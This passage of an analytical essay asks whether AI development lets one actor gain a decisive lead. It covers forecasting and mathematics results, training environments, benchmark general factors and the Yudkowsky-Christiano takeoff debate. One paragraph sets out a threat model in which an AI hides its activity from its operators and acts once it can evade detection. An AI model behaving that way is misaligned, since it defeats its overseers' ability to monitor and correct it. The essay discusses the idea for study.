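Sotala thinks an expert needs both a stock of patterns and the ability to combine them in a mental simulation, and he expects AI to have an advantage in simulation. According to Klein, people's simulations rarely include more than about three causes and six steps. For example, one professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism by tracking only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His main mistake was believing the government's promise to close unproductive factories. An AI could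 add the government's caution as a fourth factor, then include many more than a person can hold in mind.

Sotala thinks that even a modest improvement in simulation could be very valuable. He cites the *superforecasters*, the most accurate participants in a forecasting tournament that Tetlock ran. They predicted events 300 days ahead better than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead, and they probably did not consider vastly more factors. Most of them also had no special knowledge of the subjects they were asked about, which seems to conflict with the idea that capability comes from expertise in each domain. But they did acquire some knowledge as they worked. For example, one superforecaster who had to estimate whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium began by studying how long polonium survives in a body.

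### Mathematics in 2026

In 2017, Sotala observed that theorem-proving software could determine which steps in a proof were valid but not which were worth taking. He expected that combining it with an AI's learned intuition might eventually produce superhuman mathematical ability. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can check each step of a proof immediately, without an expert or an experiment.

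On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof also existed in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles two other central conjectures in the same area of mathematics, as OpenAI explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

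Computer checking also improves on the feedback that human mathematicians get from one another. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, was about 15,000 pages long. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, converted it into a computer-checked proof in 24 days. They found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

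People still do research in mathematics. In November, an Anthropic mathematician who had been working with the company's Claude model announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that extends to a more general version. A separate proof of the general version, made without AI, came out the same day, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Programming has some of the same advantages, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. The feedback is less complete, because a program can pass every test and still do something its users don't want. A proof checker's feedback is also limited, since it doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving.

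### Forecasting in 2026

Political forecasting is a harder test, given what Kahneman and Klein thought of it. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional human forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots' score fell from −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 to −20.03 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer.

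The summer gap is far too small to show that the humans were better, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time by chance. The best individual professionals still had an edge. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, has had similar results. Competitors answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 contest, humans came first and second and a bot came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which warns that luck plays a large part. In September, bots took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

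In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks language models are close to matching the best humans on social and political questions. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with one of the companies that make the bots, so he has some interest in the answer, but his new view fits the Metaculus results.

A second comparison, ForecastBench, provides weaker evidence. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a statistical tie. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with people who stopped participating two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection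 is fair, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Another problem, described in *The copier line*, is that some ForecastBench questions show forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot could get a respectable score on such questions by copying the price, without any expertise.

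These results are consistent with Kahneman and Klein's view, which was about long-term forecasts. Sotala notes that people can predict political events up to about a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, but that accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. The Metaculus questions were settled within months. AI has therefore roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-term questions, where skill was already possible.

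Short-term forecasting also suits learning from records. A developer can ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends and grade the answers immediately. This method is less useful for ten-year forecasts, because the training data would have to end ten years ago. The model would be badly out of date, and there are few separate decades to practise on.

### Driving in 2026

An AI that learns to drive has to collect much of its experience physically. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Yet in November, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway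 patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

Kahneman and Klein mention experienced firefighters who face a fire in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters are real experts, but they have had no chance to learn this situation. Waymo's cars can face the same problem. Waymo can practise a situation in simulation only if somebody already knows that it exists and how people behave in it. Otherwise the cars have to encounter it on the road, where the number of cars and driving hours limits how many miles they can collect. An AI mathematician, by contrast, can make thousands of attempts at a lemma overnight.

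### How developers buy expertise

Most professional work lies somewhere between mathematics and driving. No computer can check a legal memo the way Lean checks a proof, and a lawyer may wait years to learn how a contract holds up in court. AI developers therefore pay experts to provide the feedback.

In the simplest arrangement, an expert writes a realistic task and a good answer to it, and the model learns to produce similar answers. Often the expert also writes a marking scheme so that another AI can grade the model's attempts. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), for example, contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 separate marking criteria, written by 262 physicians. OpenAI built it to test models, but developers can use the same kind of marking scheme for training.

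A *training environment* goes further by simulating a workplace, such as an online shop or an accounting system, with tasks to do and a program that checks the results. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high scores. This gives the model the practice with feedback that Klein describes, but in days rather than years.

Developers spend heavily on expert work and training environments. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers' Workload* that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write tasks and build financial models. Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI developers, said the same month that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,000 hours of work a day from one supplier. TechCrunch's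 *Silicon Valley bets big on "environments" to train AI agents* (2025) reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

The cost of training a model looks more reasonable when spread over all its copies. A hospital has to train each new doctor separately, but a developer that has taught a model to read X-rays can run as many copies as its computers allow.

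The method has weaknesses that the psychologists would have predicted. Experts such as the nurses have know-how they cannot put into words, so they cannot include it in a marking scheme. This know-how is also hard for a rival to copy. With a bad marking scheme, the model, like the typhoid doctor, gets steady confirmation that it is doing well while it learns the wrong thing. Criteria written by people may also limit how good the model can become, though the limit is probably somewhat above the experts' own level. Kahneman and Klein note that chess grandmasters could recognise the strength of Kasparov's ideas once led through the moves, although they couldn't have found those ideas themselves.

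People disagree about what to infer about AI from this spending. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), takes it as a sign that models still learn poorly, because a good learner would not need a specially built course for each piece of software. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. Patel thinks the reply missed the point, which is that people are valuable at work because nobody has to build a training programme for every small part of their job, and these parts differ between laboratories and even from day to day.

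Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, agrees that models trained on only a few do poorly in others. But in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), it predicts that this will change when developers train models on thousands of varied environments at once. It cites as a precedent GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could pick up new tasks from a few examples after training on an enormous range of text. Mechanize would profit if developers believed this prediction, but it could still be correct.

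The spending does not show whether Patel is right, since a developer might buy the same environments either way. Even a model that could learn accounting on the job would be more useful if it already knew how to do it. Better evidence would come from how models perform in domains that nobody has paid to teach them. If Patel is right, models should keep doing badly in those domains until someone builds environments for them, and a developer's choice of what to buy would largely determine which capabilities its AI has.

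## Whether general ability can replace expertise in many domains

Patel and Mechanize disagree about how far an AI's training in some domains carries over to others. If nearly all of it carries over, the second premise is much weaker, because one general ability would produce expertise wherever an actor applied it.

### How one ability might produce the others

Bostrom's argument works even for an AI that starts out narrow. *Superintelligence 8* summarises his point that some narrow skills can produce others, so an AI with strong AI research skills might build its own social skills. Intelligence amplification differs from the other five superpowers, such as hacking, because an AI that is superhuman at improving AI could indirectly gain every other skill.

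This is technically compatible with the second premise, since Bostrom's AI still ends up with expertise in each domain, but one domain would then matter far more than the rest. The argument's weak point is that a better learner still needs data to learn from. An AI could probably improve its social skills by studying the huge written record of human conversation, but skill at AI research wouldn't give it recordings of a particular submarine.

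Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went further in a long debate with Hanson, which began on their shared blog in 2008 and was collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that a single AI would at some point take only weeks or even hours to become far smarter than anything else around, which he called "foom". Part of his case was that chimpanzee brains are a lot like ours, yet only humans have built rockets. He thought humans must have some important improvement in *architecture*, the overall design of a mind. Our ancestors were never selected for skill in chemistry or rocket engineering, so these skills seem to have come along with something more general. If so, a few insights into that design might be enough to give a machine all of them.

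The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related argument from neuroscience. He thinks the brain handles most useful tasks with a fairly simple learning algorithm, while others think it is a collection of specialised modules, each with its own algorithm. Whoever found a similar learning algorithm could apply it to one domain after another.

Hanson instead attributes the human advantage to a one-time change that let people accumulate knowledge through culture. In his view, a single human without that culture isn't so impressive. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he added that language and culture seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain. He also said that evidence of an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates could change his mind.

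### A large stock of content

For Hanson, "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, which comes from having many mental tools. A few of the tools are very general, but he thinks most of the value lies in the more specific ones. To outdo the whole world across the board, a project would therefore need better versions of thousands of tools, far more than he thinks one team can produce. Hanson compares people who expect one team to succeed to somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. This person imagines a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop and uses it to make the whole town submit to him.

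In 2008, Hanson's favourite example of the right approach was Cyc, a project in which the computer scientist Doug Lenat and his staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from one of his earlier programs that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and took it as a sign that researchers overrated architecture.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson predicted AI's development very well. About 15 years after their debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviewed the predictions that events had already tested and gave Hanson a slight edge. Readers disagreed, often over how to interpret the same facts. Today's language models have a fairly simple architecture that also works for images and speech, which fits Yudkowsky's view, and nobody types in their knowledge as Lenat's staff did. One reader thought deep learning shouldn't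 have worked at all if Hanson's theory were right. Another would have sided with Hanson on the importance of content, because the most useful AI systems rely heavily on imitating human experts. The review also faulted Yudkowsky for expecting clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power.

Domain knowledge turned out to be essential, but a general method can learn it in bulk from text. Most of that text is also available to a leader's rivals, so the leader's advantage has to come from something they lack, such as more computers, a better method, or expert work it has paid for.

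Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* describes Eric Drexler's suggestion, in the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, that advanced AI may take the form of many separate services rather than one general system. One service translates, another plans a car's route, and others develop and test new services. Learning how to do a task is a separate service from doing it. Together, these services could do everything a superintelligent agent could do, including AI research, but none would have a wide enough scope to take over the world. Different firms could own them, in which case no firm would automatically lead in all of them.

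The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted that the specialized services Drexler described would probably come first, but expected a single general agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one. In computer vision and language, he reasoned, systems that learned a whole task from start to finish had beaten systems that people assembled from separately designed parts. Another critic pointed out that many services would need similar faculties, so merging them would be more efficient. The writer Peter McCluskey used curing cancer as an example. Under Drexler's approach, people would break the goal into smaller tasks and check each one, which might delay the cure by hours to months compared with a single agent.

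Hanson thought these critics ignored what economists know about firms. A company tends to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its other decisions or is hard to put in a contract. Otherwise it does better to buy. Most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow into the few giants that Marx expected to take over each industry, and Hanson saw no reason why AI should be an exception.

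So far, the leading AI models look more like what Shah expected, since most are at least meant to do everything. Exceptions include models that specialise in writing software, and the companies that sell general models still buy much of their training material from suppliers.

Shah's position on generality lies between Yudkowsky's and Hanson's. He thinks that a few underlying factors, such as the ability to take in human culture, explain why people can learn so many tasks so quickly. Almost every task needs roughly human levels of these factors, so an AI that lacks one of them will be poor at nearly everything. In the example of the two bakeries, a baker who can't follow a written recipe or keep an oven at a steady temperature will bake hardly anything well. Once the baker has learned both, they can make most of the recipes in the cookbook, although croissants will still take some practice.

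### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced a program that both sides of this dispute have cited as evidence for their view. Earlier versions of its Go program AlphaGo had started by studying thousands of games between people. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a new version that started with no human games.

The neural network in DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random. The program played a game against itself, using a search procedure guided by the network to look ahead and choose moves. It then adjusted the network to better predict the chosen moves and the eventual winner. The improved network made the search stronger, so the next games were better to learn from, and the cycle repeated millions of times.

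DeepMind also simplified the program's design. The earlier program used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both. Its only input was the black and white stones on the board, without the features that engineers had previously designed by hand. It also no longer used fast random games to estimate who was winning. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, while that earlier version had used 48. After 40 days, it was also stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top player.

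Yudkowsky argued in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that human knowledge of Go was the kind of accumulated content that was supposed to prevent rapid gains. Players had developed tactics and opening sequences over centuries, and experts taught them to children from an early age. DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge, and its program got better. Yudkowsky also thought that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory shouldn't have been able to pull so far ahead, because it would have needed components from many other companies. He was also struck by how quickly Go programs improved without any AI improving its own design. In about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that the comparison was no longer interesting.

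Hanson replied that one large gain is weak evidence of how large gains usually are. He compared it to a single big earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of the distribution of earthquake sizes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He later told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was out of line with perfectly smooth progress, but not with the uneven progress of the previous 70 years of computing. He also pointed out that programmers have long had simple general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, and saw no sign that it would make further tools unnecessary.

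Hanson's reply is a fair point about statistics, but it doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky's point about content. In Go, centuries of human expertise turned out to be unnecessary. But Go may not be typical, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and so can learn it without a human tradition. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and suggested that his opponents claim instead that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. He wanted them to write this claim down so that people could watch for evidence against it. It looks sound for the intensive care nurses' unpublished cues, which no AI could have worked out by playing against itself.

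GPT-2 and GPT-3 may be a second case like AlphaGo Zero. When Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's essay some years later, he thought much of it also applied to these language models, which have a very simple design and beat many specialised programs with the help of a great deal of computing power. By Hanson's own standard, this should count for more than AlphaGo Zero did alone. But it supports only Yudkowsky's conclusion that specialised designs are dispensable, not that human content is, because GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

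AlphaGo Zero's training method could be used on other games with clear rules, but the trained network could only play Go. DeepMind's overwhelming lead in Go therefore gave it no lead in writing software or designing chips. To lead in those fields, it would have had to train again using feedback on software or chips.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

Language models are much broader than AlphaGo Zero, and developers test hundreds of them on the same *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If ability is general, a model that beats another at mathematics should usually beat it at programming too.

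General ability usually does replace expertise in many domains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that tests of human mental abilities correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.50 on average.

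Researchers can also compute the single number per model that accounts for the most variation in scores. The share it accounts for depends on which tests they include. Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one number accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models. Epoch AI reports in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that the share was only about half for a more varied collection, which included tests of video understanding, computer use and a factory-building game.

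*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful of these analyses. Zhu analyzed the 96 entries on a public leaderboard in July 2026 that had scores on all twelve of its main benchmarks, though some entries were the same model with different settings. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before looking at the results. A single number per entry accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

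Much of this pattern could arise because newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Tests that span several years will then agree even if the abilities behind them are separate. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, those with the biggest feet will read best because they are older. To correct for this, Zhu subtracted from each score the part predicted by the model's release date. The main factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, ranging from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. When Zhu counted each model only once, the fall was 24 points.

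After this correction, one factor still explains most of the shared variation in test scores. This result matters for leads because an actor's serious rivals usually have models of about the same age.

Zhu also checked whether four benchmarks based on paid professional work or tasks with many steps measured something the other benchmarks did not. They did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had set in advance. A single average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in models' scores on these four, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement is hard to interpret because it reversed when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods, though those methods fitted the scores less well.

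Krakauer thinks the common factor may be weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. But the later group had only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change.

A common factor also doesn't prove a common ability. Hanson noted that one would appear even if a mind consisted of independent modules, as long as each task used many of them. Suppose there are 100 modules, each good or bad independently of the others, and every task uses a random 60. Two tasks will share 36 modules on average. If all modules count equally, scores on the two tasks will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6, which is a stronger correlation than between scores on human tests. In this simple model, the correlation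 equals the fraction of modules that each task uses, so Epoch AI's 0.73 would require each task to use about 73 of the 100.

Epoch AI describes how models could get much the same benchmark scores with or without a general ability. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work. Customers want all of them, so developers with enough money improve them all at once.

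Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. A second factor, much weaker than the main one, separated models that were good at acting on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this factor were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics, where it had not made a similar effort. However, the second factor was only borderline statistically significant, and the models at both ends of it date from 2024 and 2025.

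### Time horizons by domain

A common factor shows that the same models tend to rank highest across domains, but not how good they are in each one. Almost every ten-year-old is better than almost every five-year-old at both running and arithmetic, but the ten-year-olds may still be much better at running than at arithmetic.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures this second kind of unevenness with *time horizons*. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of that time typically multiplies the model's odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at roughly 35% of two-hour tasks.

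METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) collected published scores on nine benchmarks and estimated how long people would need for the tasks in each. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, or complete tasks on websites, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

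These figures let us convert a gap in ability into a gap in time. A fifty-fold gap is between five and six doublings. If each takes four months, the weaker domain needs almost two years to reach the level software had at the start, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. At the self-driving software's pace, it would need more than nine years. If both domains keep growing at the same rate, software stays fifty times ahead.

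The estimates are rough because METR had to guess how long the tasks in many benchmarks take people, as nobody had timed them. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain some of the computer-use gap, since one benchmark's designers blamed them for 75% of the failures they examined. But the true spread is probably wider than the nine benchmarks show, because they mostly cover things AI is good at and largely leave out management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in America.

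These horizons are well out of date. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its software tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR still calls AI ability "jagged" and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Ability can be uneven even within one domain. On METR's tasks, which come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, rather than having a roughly even chance on each. Whether GPT-5 succeeded at these tasks therefore depended on something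 other than their length.

### What generality does to a lead

The common factor suggests that the developer with the best model will be ahead of other developers in most domains at once. But the time horizons suggest that even the best model may be far beyond human experts in one domain and still perform poorly in another. A company could therefore be ahead of all its competitors in every domain and still be far from the mix of capabilities that a decisive advantage requires.

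If general ability can replace expertise in many domains, a developer that finds a better general method will soon be ahead in all of them, including hacking, persuasion and weapons research, perhaps without having set out to work on any of these. Rivals can't protect themselves by specializing in one domain, because the leader will overtake them there too. But they only need to match the general method, so a rival that steals the leader's model, or has the same insight six months later, catches up in every domain at once.

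In the contingent world, a leader has to invest in each domain separately to win it. Leads would be easier to anticipate, since a developer that wants to excel at biology has to hire biologists or buy biological training data. A smaller actor could also put all its resources into one capability and gain a large lead in it while lagging in everything else. Rivals would need to watch many domains, but losing one would not mean losing the rest.

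The evidence so far fits a middle position in which learning methods are general but feedback is specific to each domain. A developer with a better method would then gain ground quickly where feedback is easy to get and slowly where it has to come from the physical world. METR's 2025 doubling times illustrate the difference. A developer one year ahead in software, at four months per doubling, has a model that can handle tasks eight times as long as its rival's. A one-year lead at the pace of Tesla's self-driving software gives a factor of only about 1.5.

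## Capability thresholds and sudden jumps

A model that handles tasks eight times as long as its rival can might be slightly or overwhelmingly more useful. How much more depends on the third premise, that a capability needs a certain amount of expertise before it works. This is true of some capabilities and mostly false of others.

### Three ways ideas add up

As an illustration, suppose that making perfect croissants takes ten ideas, and that we measure a baker's capability by how many croissants in a batch of 100 are good enough to sell.

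In the *gradual* shape, every idea saves another ten croissants.

| Ideas found | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croissants good enough to sell | 0 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

In the *breakthrough* shape, one idea produces most of the improvement. Here the baker's sixth idea, keeping the butter cold, saves 55 croissants, while each of the other nine saves five.

| Ideas found | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
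|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croissants good enough to sell | 0 | 25 | 80 | 95 | 100 |

In the *threshold* shape, any one mistake ruins the whole batch, so a baker who gets nine things right sells nothing.

| Ideas found | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croissants good enough to sell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If one baker has six ideas and another has five, the leader sells ten more croissants in the gradual shape and 55 more in the breakthrough shape, but neither sells any in the threshold shape. With the same one-idea lead at ten ideas to nine, the leader sells ten more in the gradual shape, five more in the breakthrough shape, and 100 more in the threshold shape, where the other baker sells none.

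Both the breakthrough and threshold shapes produce sudden jumps, but a threshold jump is harder to see coming. A breakthrough is a big discovery, and rivals who hear about it know what to copy. With a threshold, the last idea may be no more impressive than the other nine, and a rival who tracks sales gets no warning before the shop opens.

Many real capabilities grow both suddenly and gradually. A hacker who must exploit three flaws in a row to reach a bank's payment system gets no money for finding only two. But a hacker who knows about more flaws can rob more banks.

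### Hanson's argument from lumpiness

Hanson expects powerful AI to change the world quickly, but he doesn't expect one project to control the change. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says the main reason to disagree would be that AI progress is unusually *lumpy*, meaning it comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. A team that made one of these large advances might jump far ahead of the others. But according to Hanson, a large literature shows that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small improvements. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

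Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. More important papers tend to get more citations, so citations should be more unequal in a field where progress is lumpier. But the distribution of citations is nearly the same in most fields once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. For example, a paper with ten times the average is about as rare in one field as in another. If progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, citations to its recent papers should be distributed differently, but Hanson expected little difference.

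He later added that citations might depend only on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case the curve would look the same however large the best advances were. He thought this unlikely, but suggested that data on patent values might be more relevant.

Another problem with the test is that a match with the usual curve would only show that machine learning is about as lumpy as other fields, where a few papers already get far more citations than most. Hanson needs the separate literature on innovation to argue that the usual lumpiness is small.

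A more serious objection is that citations measure the size of individual ideas, not the effect of combining them. One of Hanson's readers cited the first atomic bomb, for which many small improvements each added nothing to the largest possible explosion until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. So research can progress smoothly and still produce a sudden capability once it crosses a threshold.

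I think a weaker form of Hanson's argument holds. If ideas are small and spread easily, several teams will probably approach a threshold at about the same time, so others may soon follow the first team across it. The lumpiness of ideas affects how many of them separate the teams, and the way capability rises as ideas accumulate determines how large an advantage that gap gives the leader.

Other readers thought AI might be an exception because it can help improve itself. One reader on Overcoming Bias suggested that a small lump could build on itself until it became the largest ever. Another noted that the few self-reinforcing improvements seen so far had only small effects, and asked how many more it would take to show that an unlimited one was possible.

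### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Christiano has a different reason to doubt that a decisive capability will appear suddenly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains it roughly as follows: if people can build something impressive this year, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still pretty impressive version last year. By the same reasoning, he argues that if one project's AI could take over the world, somebody else could have spent less money a little earlier to get a large military advantage, and then used it to take that project's resources.

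Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky mainly objected that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights does not necessarily have 95% of the later system's ability. He pointed out that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane did not fly at a fifth of its speed. He also could not think of a digital currency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

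Yudkowsky's most extreme example is a nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, which may split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next round, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, they will grow to about 22 billion. The two reactors could have almost identical designs. Yudkowsky expects something similar when AI becomes good enough at improving itself.

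He also argued that gradual gains in ability may not have gradual effects on the world. An AI that could hide 95% of its activity from its operators would wait, because it would expect them to catch it, while an AI that could hide everything would act. The technology might improve gradually from the first to the second, but the operators' ability to respond creates a threshold. Such thresholds seem especially important for a decisive advantage, because the holder has to overcome opponents. Nuclear deterrence has a similar threshold if, as most theorists think, destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves nothing useful.

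Christiano replied that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the dangerous one, only more slowly. If an AI can improve itself explosively in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier one would have taken off first. He agreed that individual projects often go from failing to working when somebody supplies a missing trick. But he thought this rarely happened at the frontier, because the leading projects have already found the easy tricks.

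Christiano also expects a new method to start out slightly worse than the one it will replace. In the bakery example, customers are already buying a decent pastry made another way. The first croissants are slightly worse, and rivals have time to notice them before they become better. So even if a particular recipe has a sharp threshold, the best pastry in town may improve gradually.

The two also disagreed about whether rivals would be working on the right thing. Christiano attributed AlphaGo's sudden progress to a large laboratory taking over a problem that mostly individual programmers had worked on before. He thought a similar jump would be much harder in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky answered that even a well-funded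 field has neglected approaches. When the Wright brothers flew, he said, people were spending a lot on vehicles but very little on vehicles like theirs.

They did discuss one prediction that we can now check. OpenAI had recently released Codex, an early AI system for writing code. Christiano guessed that it would quickly be worth somewhat less than $10 million a year, and that this figure would then double every year. That implies at most about $320 million by 2026. But that April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion.

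Christiano was right that weak coding assistants would come well before powerful ones, but he greatly underestimated how quickly coding assistants would become valuable. One possible reason is that customers have their own thresholds. They may pay far more for an agent that finishes a job than for one that gets 90% of the way and leaves them to find the mistakes. Christiano's underestimate gives little support to Yudkowsky's view, since Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him.

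### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examines how often technologies have improved in sudden jumps. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose measures of performance and collected historical data. At each new data point, they compared the progress with what the earlier trend predicted.

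The researchers measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers counted discontinuities of more than ten years and called them large if they reached 100. They called a discontinuity *robust* if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

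The researchers found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years in 38 trends, from 63 separate events. Only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust. About a third of the trends had at least one such discontinuity, but the researchers had deliberately looked for trends that might jump, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. Large robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. This fits Hanson's view that most progress is ordinary, although 14% is enough to matter.

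*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events and looks for what they have in common. Several involve thresholds, most clearly the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but its range was far short of the necessary 1,600 miles. By the time an aeroplane had that range, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so 16 years of gradual improvement showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

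The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957, caused a similar jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is going extremely fast when it starts to coast. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires a speed of about 7,000 knots, so the first missile that could make it had to be far faster than any aeroplane of the time. She notes that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this. Rivals can anticipate a threshold if they measure the components of a capability before the whole thing works.

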